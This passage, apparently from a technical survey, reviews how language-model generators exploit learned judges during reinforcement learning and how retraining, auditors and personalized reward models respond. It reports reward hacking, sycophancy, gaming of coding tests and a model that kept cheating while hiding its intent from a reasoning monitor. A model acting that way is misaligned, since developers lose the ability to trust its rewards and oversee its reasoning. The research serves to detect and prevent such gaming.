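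| Generator, billions of parameters | Judge, billions of parameters | Short-answer lead at peak, Elo points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 4 | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7 | 4 | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4 | 1.7 | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4 | 4 | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4 | 8 | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4 | 14 | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8 | 4 | 302 | 158 to 573 |

Short-answer judges did better in seven of the eight settings, and five of those leads are clearly above zero. The average lead is 126 points, which on the usual Elo scale means winning about two comparisons in three. The intervals cover only the uncertainty in the comparisons, not the variation between training runs.

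Generators trained with reasoning judges also lost more of their gains, falling an average of 130 rating points from their peak by the end of training, compared with 60 for those trained with short-answer judges. With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the largest generator peaked at around step 130 and the 4-billion-parameter one at around step 320, while the two smaller ones were near their best at the end. Larger generators may learn to exploit a judge's weaknesses sooner, but Raychev and colleagues did not establish the cause.

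A judge can get worse as a reward while its accuracy improves. Raychev and colleagues saved a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge at several stages of its training. The judge agreed with the gold evaluator on 79.2% of test pairs after 250 steps and 82.3% after 300, but the 250-step version trained a better generator.

The test uses pairs of stories that people wrote, and every mistake counts equally. In training, the judge scores the generator's stories, so which mistakes matter depends on what the generator writes. Suppose one judge errs at random on 20% of test pairs, and another errs on only 5%, always by overrating stories with a certain kind of opening. The second judge is more accurate on the test, but the generator can learn to use that kind of opening in every story.

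The two kinds of judge also differed in how they were trained, and either difference could explain the result, so this doesn't show that reasoning itself makes a judge easier to game. Raychev and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that because GRPO rewarded correct verdicts regardless of the reasoning behind them, the judges may have learned arguments that work only on stories like those in their training data. In RARO, where the critic keeps learning, removing the critic's reasoning made the generator worse.

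The gold evaluator is a more serious limitation because it is also a short-answer Qwen3 model. It may share errors with the short-answer judges, whose generators could then score well by exploiting those errors. Raychev and colleagues had a larger Qwen3 model compare 80 pairs of stories from two of the settings, and it preferred the short-answer judge's generator 42 times, or about half the time. They did not have people compare the stories.

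A high gold rating can also hide a fault. With a short-answer judge and a generator of 4 billion parameters each, 94% of the stories began with the same line when the gold rating peaked. The gold evaluator is given only two stories at a time, so, like the fixed judge that rewarded the abstracts about oysters, it can't detect repetition across many outputs. The experiment is therefore good evidence that accuracy on a fixed test is a poor way to choose a reward, but only weak evidence that short-answer judges lead to stories people would prefer.

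### Which flaw the generator exploits first

A judge may have many flaws, and a generator can exploit only those it stumbles on. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combine the two conditions in a quantity they call exposure:

exposure = answers per step × share of answers that show the pattern × share of those that the judge accepts.

Exposure is the expected number of wrongly rewarded answers of one kind per step at the start of training. Suppose the generator writes 256 answers per step. If 2% of them have one flaw and the judge accepts 61% of those, the exposure is 256 × 0.02 × 0.61, or about 3.1. If 1% have another flaw and the judge accepts 90% of those, the exposure is about 2.3. The second flaw looks worse in a test of the judge because the judge accepts it more often, but the generator will probably exploit the first one sooner because it is rewarded more times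 per step.

Lyu and colleagues tested this with a 1.5-billion-parameter generator on mathematics problems. Language models judged whether each answer matched the known solution. The flawed patterns were 14 kinds of answer that contained no real mathematics but that some judges accepted. Before training, the researchers measured how often each judge accepted each pattern on 471 problems, and how often the generator produced it in 4,000 answers. A hidden program checked which answers were really correct.

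The generator by itself produced these patterns in only 19 of 174,760 answers, so the total exposure would have been below 0.03 even if a judge had accepted every one. Lyu and colleagues therefore planted the patterns. They took 2,000 of the generator's own correct answers, replaced some with flawed ones so that each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples, and fine-tuned the generator on the resulting set. They rotated these shares between runs so that a pattern's frequency did not depend on how readily judges accepted it.

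The 36 main runs covered seven judges and lasted 300 steps each. A pattern counted as exploited when wrong but accepted answers of that kind rose by at least 5 percentage points in two successive checks, which happened in 12 runs. In all 12, the pattern with the highest exposure was exploited first. The pattern the judge accepted most often was exploited first in only six of these runs, and the pattern the generator produced most often in only two. The three runs without planted patterns showed no exploitation.

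These 12 runs all used hard problems, which the generator had solved once or twice in eight attempts before fine-tuning. Another 12 runs used easy problems, and none of them showed exploitation, although some patterns in them had higher exposure than many that succeeded on hard problems. Much of the difference comes from GRPO, which reinforces an accepted answer more strongly when the judge accepts few others in the group. Early in training, judges that could be fooled accepted about 20% of answers to hard problems and 64% of answers to easy ones, so an accepted answer had an advantage of about 1.9 on hard problems and 0.7 on easy ones. The two sets of problems also came partly from different sources, which may have contributed to the difference.

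Exposure also predicted roughly when exploitation would begin. Exploitation of a pattern began after the generator had collected between 234 and 804 rewards for it, so a pattern with twice the exposure took about half as long. If 300 rewards were enough and the rates stayed constant, the pattern with an exposure of 3.1 would take 96 steps and the one with 2.3 would take 130. In practice the rates rise, because each reward makes the pattern more common.

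Planting all 14 patterns replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, far more contamination than a developer would normally expect. Lyu and colleagues therefore ran six more experiments with only two patterns each, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose each pair so that exposure predicted the generator would exploit one pattern, while either acceptance or frequency alone predicted the other, and they recorded their predictions before training. The predictions based on exposure were correct in all six experiments. One pair resembled the worked example, with patterns that the judge accepted 61% and 90% of the time. The generator exploited the first pattern because it produced that pattern more often.

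Once the first pattern fills most of each group, exposure no longer predicts which pattern spreads. The average reward approaches the first pattern's acceptance rate, say 61%, so a pattern that the judge accepts 90% of the time earns more than the average and spreads, provided the generator still produces it. In three of the four two-pattern runs where the first winner had the lower acceptance rate, the other pattern replaced it by the end.

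In one case from the experiments, the more accurate judge was easier to game. A judge fine-tuned to check mathematics answers assessed 97.9% of the generator's ordinary answers correctly, compared with 93.3% for the model it was fine-tuned from. But the fine-tuned judge accepted two of the flawed patterns on more than 60% of problems, while the original model accepted them on 13% and 37%. The generator exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs with hard problems and the original model in one.

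This kind of audit needs a list of flaws to look for. Lyu and colleagues used 14 known patterns, one small generator and short training runs. A larger generator might find an unlisted flaw. The 12 exploited runs also started from only three fine-tuned models, so they are not 12 independent tests. A pattern too rare to matter in one model may be common enough to matter in another, as happened on Countdown-Code when the fine-tuning data contained a little cheating.

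## Whether retraining the judge prevents gaming

A fixed judge keeps its flaws for the whole of training, so the generator has plenty of time to find them. The obvious remedy is to retrain the judge on the generator's latest answers. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. Gaming arises because the generator moves towards answers unlike those the judge learned from.
2. Retraining gives the judge those answers.
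3. Correct labels for them are available.
4. The judge learns to mark down each exploit before the generator gains much from it.

If all four premises are true, gaming stays bounded, because exploits still appear but none is rewarded for long. Two results fit this conclusion. RAL's co-trained judge avoided the collapse that a fixed judge produced, and VARL's discriminator suppressed cheating that a flawed verifier rewarded. But both experiments changed several things at once, so the premises need separate tests.

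### Whether gaming comes from unfamiliar answers

Developers originally adopted retraining because they believed the first premise. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) explains that a reward model trained on the starting generator's answers learns from few good ones, so its scores become unreliable as the generator improves. Some developers therefore asked people to judge the updated generator's answers, retrained the reward model, trained the generator again, and repeated the cycle. According to the survey, this works but is slow and expensive.

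In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) measured how repeatedly retraining the judge affects gaming. They ran four rounds with a 410-million-parameter generator and much smaller reward models. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter gold model, standing in for people, compared answers to 1,000 prompts. The gold score turned negative in the first round once the KL divergence from the starting model passed about 200, but in the fourth round it stayed positive even at high divergence.

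One variant separated the effect of fresh answers from the effect of more data by training each reward model only on the newest comparisons. The last judge therefore had no more data than the first, and the generator restarted from the same point every time. The gold score still stayed positive, so training the judge on the optimised answers helped even without more data. Keeping the comparisons from all four rounds worked even better, as expected from the earlier finding that more preference data delays over-optimisation.

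But a judge can also be wrong about answers that the generator already writes. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had a 1.7-billion-parameter model write 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and then judge its own work. With one program per problem, the model's approval rate was 20 percentage points higher than the true pass rate. When the model selected the best of the 16 by its own judgment, the gap grew to 59 points, while the true pass rate rose only from 27% to 29%. No training took place, so all the programs were the generator's ordinary output. More such programs would not have helped the judge without labels showing which ones worked.

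### Where the labels come from

The labels can come from four places, and each kind misleads the judge in a different way.

| Source of labels | What a label records | When it misleads the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Reference answers | Where the answer came from | The generated answer is good, or the reference is bad |
| Verifier | Whether the answer passes a check | The check has a gap, or rejects a correct answer |
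| People's choices | Which answer a person preferred | The person misses a flaw |
| The judge's own verdicts | Which answer the judge already prefers | The judge is wrong |

**Reference answers** allow the judge to be retrained without further labelling. *Adversarial Preference Optimization* (2023) alternates between training the reward model to score "golden" human responses above the generator's samples and training the generator to raise the scores its responses receive from the reward model. The reward model became steadily more accurate without new preference data, and the generators gave better responses than those trained with several other methods, including DPO.

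SPIN, an earlier method, trains a model to make reference answers more likely and its own answers less likely. *Self-Generative Adversarial Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (Wu, Wang and Yao, 2026) criticises SPIN for treating every generated answer as worse than a reference. SPIN penalises a correct solution even if it differs from the reference only in its wording.

This does little harm with a discriminator when the references contain the same correct answer, because that answer still scores higher than a wrong one. It mainly harms good answers that no reference contains.

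*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) used a verifier to label answers for training a learned judge, which then supplied the reward. The verifier checks final answers to mathematics problems by fixed rules. In a test, 345 of the 360 answers it accepted were correct, but it missed 204 of the 549 correct answers because it could not read many of the formats. The judge handles unusual formats better, but a generator can game it.

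At each step, the generator writes 16 solutions to a problem, the judge sees the known answer and scores them, and GRPO updates the generator. The judge then trains on one pair of solutions. The better one is a solution that the verifier accepted. Another language model creates the worse one by rewriting the better one to end in a wrong answer, and the verifier checks that it fails. The table gives average percent accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems.

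| Generator | Before training | Fixed judge | Verifier alone | Cooper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 54.6 | 29.2 | 57.5 | 58.0 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 38.5 | 24.8 | 42.2 | 42.7 |

(The *Cooper* paper prints 38.9 for Qwen with the fixed judge, but the five scores in that row average 29.2.)

With the fixed judge, Qwen's reward jumped to nearly 1 around step 120, just as its accuracy collapsed. The reward stayed near 0.5 with the retrained judge. Accuracy on a standard test would not have predicted this difference, because the two judges scored almost the same (89.4% for the fixed judge and near 89.7% throughout for the retrained one).

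This is good evidence that retraining with accurate labels can stop gaming, but weaker evidence that the judge is necessary, since the verifier alone did almost as well. Hong and colleagues also leave open why the method works. The judge never trains on the generator's wrong solutions, so its training data may not include any actual exploits. Perhaps it is enough that the two solutions in each pair share the generator's current style and differ mainly in correctness.

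People's choices don't require a rule for correctness, but people miss flaws, and Zhou cites evidence that RLHF can teach models to mislead the people who evaluate them. Retraining the judge on those people's choices would remove only the exploits they notice. The experiment by Wolf and colleagues could not reveal this problem because the same gold model supplied the labels and measured the results, so any exploit missed in the labels would also have been missed in the results.

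Wang and colleagues describe a similar effect with an automated monitor. The monitor checked a coding model's written reasoning for signs of cheating, and developers then made the monitor's verdict part of the reward. The model continued to cheat but learned not to reveal its intentions in its reasoning.

**The judge's own verdicts** are easy to collect, but they can't correct the judge. A self-rewarding model writes answers, judges them, and trains on its own verdicts. Zhou tested this on school mathematics with a 4-billion-parameter model. The model answered with little reasoning, which kept its accuracy low, and DPO then trained it to favor the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. After two rounds, the judge accepted 94% of test answers, up from 72%, but accuracy had gone from 21% to 20%. In a control run that rewarded matching the known answer, accuracy rose by three points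 and the judge became no more lenient.

The judge can accept at most 100% of answers, so its acceptance rate can exceed the generator's accuracy by at most 1 − accuracy. When the generator reasoned step by step and was right 84% of the time, the gap after training was only 9 points. Self-rewarding is therefore most dangerous on problems the generator usually gets wrong, which are also the ones where it has the most to learn.

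*Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) reports that a small model trained on its own verdicts about moral arguments became more decisive but also more pliable. None of the paper's runs used a fixed judge, so the cause may be training on argument quality in general rather than self-judging.

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, also train the judge on its own scores but give it more information. Their method, R2M, feeds the reward model the generator's hidden states, the numbers the network computes internally as it processes an answer. After each generator update, R2M pairs the highest- and lowest-scoring answers in each group and trains the reward model to score the first above the second. A second term in the loss widens the differences between scores. R2M updates only a small part of the reward model, so it adds little computation.

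The reward model's agreement with recorded preferences rose from 72.3% to 77.4% with one generator and to 78.6% with another. The table shows the percentage of comparisons each generator won. The chat figures are corrected for length.

| Task | Fixed judge | Judge retrained on its own verdicts | R2M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, 8-billion-parameter generator | 28.4 | 31.0 | 34.5 |
| Summaries, 2.8-billion-parameter generator | 75.3 | 66.9 | 81.6 |

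Retraining on the judge's own verdicts without the hidden states helped a little in chat but did considerable harm in summarisation. The hidden states seem to carry useful information, because replacing them with random noise lowered R2M's chat score to 25.4. But if the reward model overrates an exploit, it ranks the exploit first in its pair, and the update reinforces the mistake. Huang and colleagues did not plant an exploit or compare the reward with a gold evaluator during training, so their results show that R2M makes a better judge but not whether it stops gaming.

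### Whether the judge learns in time

A judge can learn to penalise an exploit only after some model has used it. In each round, Wolf and colleagues collected two answers to each of 1,000 prompts. An exploit that appeared in 0.3% of answers would turn up about six times, which is probably too few to teach the judge much. The generator then trained for 6,000 steps before the next comparisons. In Lyu and colleagues' exposure experiments, a pattern began to spread rapidly after 234 to 804 rewards, so an exploit could easily spread within one of Wolf and colleagues' rounds.

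Cooper's judge updates at every step and can respond much sooner, but only because a program supplies the labels. People would label far too slowly for this. Developers who need human labels must accept that some exploits will spread before the judge is retrained on them, or look for exploits in advance.

In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) train one model to write errors that a judge will miss. The judge is a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. The first model rewrites one step of a correct solution, and the judge decides whether the step is still correct. A program labels the rewritten step by comparing its meaning, its names and numbers, and its order of operations with the reference solution. The judge receives 1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. The rewriting model receives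 1 for an error that the judge misses, 0 for one that the judge catches, and −1 if the step is still correct. Half of the judge's training examples are original steps, and the rest come from current and earlier versions of the rewriting model.

To limit circling, both models use optimistic updates. Each update doubles the current slope and subtracts the previous one, so a model responds partly to how its opponent is changing. In the two-number game with a step size of 0.5, eight optimistic updates bring the pair from (1, 0) to within 0.40 of the matching point, while eight ordinary updates leave it 2.44 away. Optimistic updates also seem to help in practice. A 20-billion-parameter model guided by the finished judge solved 91.0% of 500 mathematics problems, compared with 84.6% when guided by a judge trained with ordinary updates.

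Juneja and colleagues then used their judge as the reward for a 12-billion-parameter generator. The generator's accuracy on the same problems rose from 76.8% to 86.8%, while a reward for correct final answers raised it to only 80.0%. The judge still missed some kinds of error, such as a solution that applied a test for alternating series to a series whose terms do not alternate. Juneja and colleagues suspect that the rewriting model had trouble producing errors of this kind. A larger rewriting model improved the results more than a larger judge did, which is consistent with their explanation.

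The attacker can also target the reward model directly. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) keeps the reward model fixed and adds a second judge, the Auditor. A generator called the Hacker learns to get high scores from the reward model without the Auditor detecting it. The Auditor uses the reward model's hidden states to estimate the probability that an answer is genuine. A Hacker answer serves as an example of an exploit for the Auditor if it scores well above the answer people preferred, but its hidden states don't differ from the rejected answer's in the way the preferred answer's do.

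After this contest, the main generator trains on a combined reward:

reward = reward model's score × (Auditor's probability)^γ,

where γ is 2 or 3, depending on the task. Genuine answers kept about 80% of their original reward, and exploits kept 5% to 7%. The table gives the results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Sycophancy here means giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees.

| Measure | Before training | Reward model alone | Reward model retrained once | With the Auditor |
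|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy, % | 34.1 | 67.6 | 43.1 | 36.4 |
| Length of summaries, tokens | 142 | 341 | 184 | 157 |
| Gaming of coding tests, % | 3.8 | 56.9 | 32.3 | 18.4 |

Retraining the reward model once on the Hacker's answers removed 73% of the rise in sycophancy but only 46% of the rise in gaming of coding tests. The Auditor removed 93% and 73%, respectively. Beigi and colleagues argue that the generator can eventually get around a one-time retraining, while the Auditor works throughout training. But the Auditor's weights are also fixed once the main generator starts to train. Its advantage more likely comes from its long contest with the Hacker or from its access to the hidden states.

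Like the step judge, the Auditor is good mainly at detecting the exploits its opponent found. In another set of runs, an Auditor trained on coding lowered the gaming of coding tests from 61.3% to 19.6%, while one trained on sycophancy lowered it only to 48.2%. Searching in advance lets the judge learn about exploits sooner, but the search may miss the exploit that the generator will use.

### Shared errors, accents and shrinking gains

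Even if the judge learns quickly, it and the generator may converge on the same error. Wang and colleagues argue that this often happens when judges and generators adapt to each other. If both models treat the same false claim as true, the judge will not penalise it, and retraining changes nothing unless the labels come from a better-informed source.

Using several judges from different developers did not prevent gaming when Zhou tested it with three families of models. An answer counted as accepted only if all three judges accepted it. They accepted 44% of the self-rewarding model's wrong answers before training and 65% afterwards. When all three judges supplied the reward, the share of wrong answers they accepted rose more, from 41% to 73%. A fourth judge, which played no part in training, went from accepting 56% to accepting 85%, because the generator had learned to write errors that look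 right to language models in general.

A better remedy was to make the judge write down its own answer before it assessed the generator's. A judge that works independently accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake, so it can't accept wrong answers more often than it makes mistakes. This judge solved 93% of the problems, which puts the limit at 7%. It accepted 72% of wrong answers when its instructions merely told it to recompute the answer, but only 1.2% when it had to commit to an answer first. As a training reward, a judge that solved each problem without seeing the generator's answer accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. This prevented gaming, but the generator's accuracy hardly changed.

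Having the judge commit to its own answer first works only if the judge can solve the problem and the answer can be matched exactly. On coding problems, committing first helped the larger judges but made a 1.7-billion-parameter judge slightly worse. A judge can't check a grant abstract by writing its own and seeing whether the two match, so the objection still applies to open-ended writing.

The judge may also learn to recognize the generator's habits of wording instead of the flaw. The generator could then change those habits without fixing the flaw. Reference labels make this mistake more likely because they record only an answer's source. Language models do respond to such differences between sources. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) found that most judges favored answers from related models more than people and unrelated judges did.

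Developers can reduce this risk by giving good and bad examples the same style. Cooper does this by turning a correct solution into a wrong one, and the step judge's training does much the same with single steps. Neither study tested whether this explains its results. Beigi and colleagues tested for a different shortcut. They had chosen the Auditor's examples partly by the direction in which hidden states differed, so they built a test set in which that direction was misleading. The Auditor's chance of ranking a genuine answer above an exploit fell only from 82% to 79%, while that of a detector using the direction alone fell from 64% to 43%, which is worse than guessing. But the genuine answers came from a dataset and the Hacker wrote the exploits, so the Auditor could still be recognising the Hacker's style. Adding honest answers written by the Hacker would show whether it is.

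The last objection is that each round of retraining helps less than the one before. Wolf and colleagues found that improvements levelled off after three rounds and that some over-optimisation remained after four. Defenders of retraining can reply that gains should shrink if gaming is bounded, since each round leaves less to correct. The results partly support this, because the gap between the reward model's score and the gold score narrowed over successive rounds. But the models were small, and a more capable generator might find exploits that these models could not.

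The narrowing also depended on restarting the generator from its original weights in every round. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the previous round's generator instead, it over-optimised again in the second round, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Its answers had become too uniform, and even an accurate judge can't reward good answers that the generator no longer writes. When the generator started from a mixture of old and new weights, it recovered gradually in most runs, but not in those where it had gamed the judge most heavily.

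## How a judge is fitted to one user

Every judge described so far gives an answer the same score, whoever asked for it. This works when people mostly agree on what makes an answer good. When they disagree, the judge learns an average of their preferences, which may not match the preferences of any one person.

### Why one shared judge fails

Suppose a reward model learns from users' choices between two answers, A and B. Half the users choose A 90% of the time, and the other half choose it 10% of the time. In the Bradley-Terry model, the difference between two answers' scores equals the logarithm of the odds that one is chosen over the other. A model fitted to one user in the first half would therefore score A higher by log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, and a model fitted to one user in the second half would score B higher by the same amount. Together the users choose A half the time, so a model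 fitted to all of them learns a difference of log(0.5/0.5), or 0, and rates the answers as equal although every user strongly prefers one of them.

If the first group makes up 70% of users, A wins 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66% of the choices. The shared gap is log(0.66/0.34), which is also about 0.66. The judge now favors A for everyone, which is wrong for 30% of users. For the rest, the shared gap is less than a third of their real one.

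More data would not help, because the shared judge already fits the pooled choices perfectly. At best it predicts 50% of choices in the first case and 66% in the second. A judge given each user's group would predict 90% in both.

How much it matters to fit a judge to one user depends on how often people disagree. Two studies using the PersonalLLM dataset got very different results from a single judge shared by all users. The dataset's users are simulated, and each one's choices come from a weighted combination of existing reward models. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) found that a shared judge predicted 90.4% of choices even in the most diverse version tested. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports 48.8% on its own version, presumably because its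 users disagreed on far more of the test pairs. Accuracies from different studies are therefore hard to compare, even when the dataset has the same name.

### What makes a judge personal

A personal judge scores an answer given some user context, z:

P(the user chooses A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A | z) − r(B | z)))).

Training minimises the same loss as for an ordinary reward model, but each choice comes with the context of the user who made it. The context has to change the differences between answers' scores, because a constant added to all of one user's scores would cancel out.

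*SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) describes two obstacles to fitting a judge to one user. The first is that a user often supplies only 5 to 15 choices between answers, far too few to train a separate reward model. The second is that the choices don't come with reasons. Someone who picks a short, formal answer over a long, casual one may care about the length, the tone or something else. A personal judge therefore has to learn mostly from other people, and use the individual's few choices to work out how that individual differs from them.

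Developers have tried five main ways of doing this.

| Method | What the system keeps for each user | What a new user requires |
|---|---|---|
| Past choices in the prompt | The choices themselves | Nothing beyond a longer prompt |
| Learned user vector | A list of numbers | One pass through an encoder |
| Weighted sum of shared components | One weight per component | Usually a short fitting procedure |
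| Written persona, rubric or checklist | Text | Extra calls to a language model |
| Adapted model weights | Changes to some of the judge's weights | One or more updates from past choices |

### Past choices in the prompt

The simplest method puts the user's earlier prompts and answers into the judge's own prompt and labels each answer as chosen or rejected. In the formula, z is this text, and the judge's weights are the same for everyone. A new choice takes effect as soon as the developer adds it to the prompt. But the judge has to process the whole history each time it scores an answer, and it has to infer the user's preferences from the labels.

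Large models seem to use a person's past choices better than small ones. Ryan and colleagues tested Llama models on Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two anonymous chatbots. Adding well-chosen examples of a user's past choices raised the accuracy of a 70-billion-parameter judge from 56.7% to 62.0%. The accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter judge went from 54.2% to 53.2%, well within the margin of error.

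Wang and colleagues tested whether small judges use the labels that mark which answers a user chose and rejected. They trained judges with 0.5 billion and 1 billion parameters on simulated users and gave them four past choices per user. They then swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels on some of those choices without changing the answers. They kept a swap only if every simulated user consistent with the new labels would choose the other answer in the test pair, so a judge that used the labels correctly should have reversed its prediction. The judges reversed only 14.05% of their initially correct predictions.

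The judges did use the past choices during training. On the UF-P-2 dataset, the smaller judge reached 97.1% accuracy on its training data with them and 48.4% without them, but it reached only 53.3% on new data. Wang and colleagues suspect that the judges rely on shortcuts, such as which questions the user had asked. Another possible explanation is that the judges memorised the right verdict for each training example, since the four past choices came from a pool of 100 pairs and nearly every example had its own combination.

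The smaller judge probably made little use of the labels, which would explain both its low accuracy and its low rate of reversals. UF-P-2 has two types of user, one who prefers the more helpful answer and one who prefers the more honest one. A judge that ignored the labels would be right about half the time when the types disagree, and it would never reverse a prediction. The smaller judge came close to that, with 53.3% accuracy and 6.8% reversals.

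Telling the judge to pay attention to the labels did not reliably help. With this instruction in both training and testing, reversals rose from 6.8% to 9.0% on UF-P-2 but fell from 20.8% to 8.2% on a similar dataset with four types of user. Wang and colleagues did not run the test on large judges, which may well do better.

### A learned user vector

Another approach compresses the past choices into a short list of numbers, or vector. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024) introduced the best-known version, VPL. An encoder network reads a user's choices and outputs a probability distribution over vectors, whose spread expresses how uncertain the encoder is. The judge scores each answer together with a vector v from this distribution. In outline, the training loss is

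−log P(chosen over rejected | v) + β × KL(encoder's distribution ‖ standard distribution).

The KL term penalises the encoder for giving users distributions that differ from a standard one, which keeps it from overfitting to a handful of choices. Once trained, the encoder can produce a new user's distribution in a single pass. Lee and colleagues measured 0.2 milliseconds for this step, not counting the time the language model takes to process the choices.

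The penalty can also lead VPL to ignore the vector, a failure called posterior collapse. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that this may happen when each user supplies little data and the rest of the judge is very flexible. VPL then applies the same judge to every user.

The example with two equal groups shows why scarce data has this effect. Knowing a user's group lowers the average loss for each choice the judge predicts by 0.368, from 0.693 to 0.325. But a vector that reveals the group adds at least log 2, or 0.693, to the penalty when β is 1. If the judge predicts only one choice per user during training, the added penalty exceeds the reduction in prediction loss, so the total loss is lowest when the encoder treats all users the same. With two choices, the reduction is 0.736, slightly more than the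 minimum penalty. Real users agree on many pairs, so more than two choices would be needed.

To remedy this, Kim and Kim invent an opposite for each user, an annotator who makes every choice the other way round. The two should have mirror-image preferences, and training uses this to guide the encoder. Wang and colleagues used much the same swap as a test. In Kim and Kim's comparison, VPL stayed within 1.3 percentage points of the shared judge on every dataset, as one would expect after a collapse. Their own method improved on VPL by at most 2.5 points.

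The scale of the scores can also vary widely between users, because choices give information only about the differences between scores. One user's scores might run from −1 to 1 and another's from −10 to 10. VPL therefore converts the scores into bounded ones by comparing pairs of answers.

### A weighted sum of shared components

A judge can also describe users by how much they care about each of several qualities:

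r(answer | user) = w₁φ₁(answer) + w₂φ₂(answer) + … + w_Kφ_K(answer).

All users share the component functions φ, and each user has their own weights w. Training fits the functions to everyone's choices, so nobody has to decide in advance what each function measures. Each new user adds only K numbers, which are that user's weights.

Suppose one component measures conciseness and another measures depth. Answer A scores 3 for conciseness and 1 for depth, and answer B scores 1 and 3. For a user with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, A gets 2.8 and B gets 1.2. For a user with weights of 0.2 and 0.8, A gets 1.4 and B gets 2.6, so the same two components rank the answers in the opposite order.

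The components also limit what the judge can learn about a person. In the form Lee and colleagues describe, the weights are never negative and add up to 1, so the score gap between two answers for a user is a weighted average of the components' score gaps. If every component scores answer A above answer B, no choice of weights can describe a user who prefers B.

Two methods from 2025, LoRe and PReF, fit each user's weights separately. Lee and colleagues criticise this approach because it ignores what similar users have chosen and gives a single estimate of the weights with no measure of its reliability. People in PRISM, an international dataset of conversations with chatbots, have fewer than six conversations each on average, which leaves little data for fitting each person's weights. In Lee and colleagues' tests on the most diverse version of PersonalLLM, PReF predicted 94.4% of choices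 by users it had trained on but only 81.1% of choices by new users. The shared judge reached 90.5% on the new users without any information about them.

Lee and colleagues' own method, variational reward factorization (VRF), treats a user as a probability distribution, like VPL, but ties it to the shared components. An encoder turns each past choice i into an estimate of the user's position, with a mean μᵢ and a variance σᵢ². VRF then combines the estimates and gives more weight to the confident ones:

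user's mean = Σ(μᵢ/σᵢ²) / Σ(1/σᵢ²), user's variance = 1 / Σ(1/σᵢ²).

If one choice suggests that the user's position is 1 with variance 1, and another suggests 4 with variance 2, the combined estimate is 2 with variance 0.67. Each component also has a position and a variance. Components closer to the user get more weight, so even one choice can place a new user near tastes that the judge has learned from other users.

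VRF also makes the judge less confident when the components disagree. It divides the average gap by √(1 + πs²/8), where s² is the weighted variance of the components' gaps. For the user with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the first component favors A by 2 and the second favors B by 2. The average gap is 1.6 and s² is 1.44, so the adjusted gap is 1.28 and the probability of choosing A falls from 83% to 78%.

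One weakness is that the user's variance doesn't account for disagreement between choices. Two choices that point to opposite tastes give the same variance as two that agree, if the encoder assigns the same uncertainty to each choice. The variance therefore reflects a user's mixed tastes only if the encoder assigns high uncertainty to their individual choices.

VRF reached 95.3% overall on the most diverse version of PersonalLLM, 4.9 points above the shared judge. The gain was smaller on choices by real people, at 1.7 points on PRISM and 2.0 on one version of a dataset of Reddit summaries. The PersonalLLM result may overstate the method's benefit, because the simulated users choose by a weighted sum of reward models, as VRF assumes, and real people may not.

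### A written persona, rubric or checklist

A language model can also describe a user's preferences in words. The description is added to the judge's prompt, and the user can read and correct it, which is hardly possible with a vector.

SynthesizeMe, a method by Ryan and colleagues, builds a personalized prompt in three steps. First, a language model guesses which answer the user preferred in some of their past choices and explains why. SynthesizeMe discards the explanations that led to a wrong guess. It does this on ten random subsets of the choices and keeps the explanations that best help the model predict other choices by the same user. Second, the model turns these explanations into a short persona. Third, SynthesizeMe uses the persona to search for the most informative past choices, which it adds to the prompt.

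Checking explanations against the user's choices is meant to make up for the choices coming without reasons, but the check is weak when there are few choices to check against. With only three, a set of explanations that predicts no better than chance has a one in eight chance of getting all three right. With ten such sets, there is a 74% chance that at least one will.

The personas do contain some information about their users. PRISM's participants wrote a sentence or two about what they wanted from a chatbot, and Ryan and colleagues had another model judge whether each persona matched its user's statement. Personas written by the 70-billion-parameter model matched 56.1% of the time, compared with 46% to 47% when they were paired with a random user. On Chatbot Arena, accuracy rose by about 0.8 points with each additional past choice, and the full method raised an 8-billion-parameter judge's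 accuracy from 53.7% to 61.6%. On PRISM, a large judge predicted choices more accurately with SynthesizeMe's prompts, which draw on the user's behavior, than with the user's demographic details.

A persona stays the same for every question, but people want different things from different answers. Someone may want a short answer while driving and a long one in the evening. In *P-CHECK*, Seo and Lee (2026) therefore write a new checklist for each question. To find where existing judges fail, they first gave four models a user's history, a question and two checklists, one justifying the answer the user chose and the other justifying the rejected answer. The models picked the right checklist 50.4% to 53.2% of the time, barely better than guessing. But when Seo and Lee supplied a good checklist, the models' accuracy at choosing between answers rose from 52–57% to 81–87%. These checklists came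 from the same user's labelled choices on the same question, so the result is closer to an upper limit than to what a judge could achieve alone. Still, the models were evidently much better at applying a user's criteria than at inferring them.

P-Check trains a 3-billion-parameter model to write the checklist from a summary of the user's history. The judge scores the answer from 1 to 10 on each criterion, and the reward is

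r = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_ns_n,

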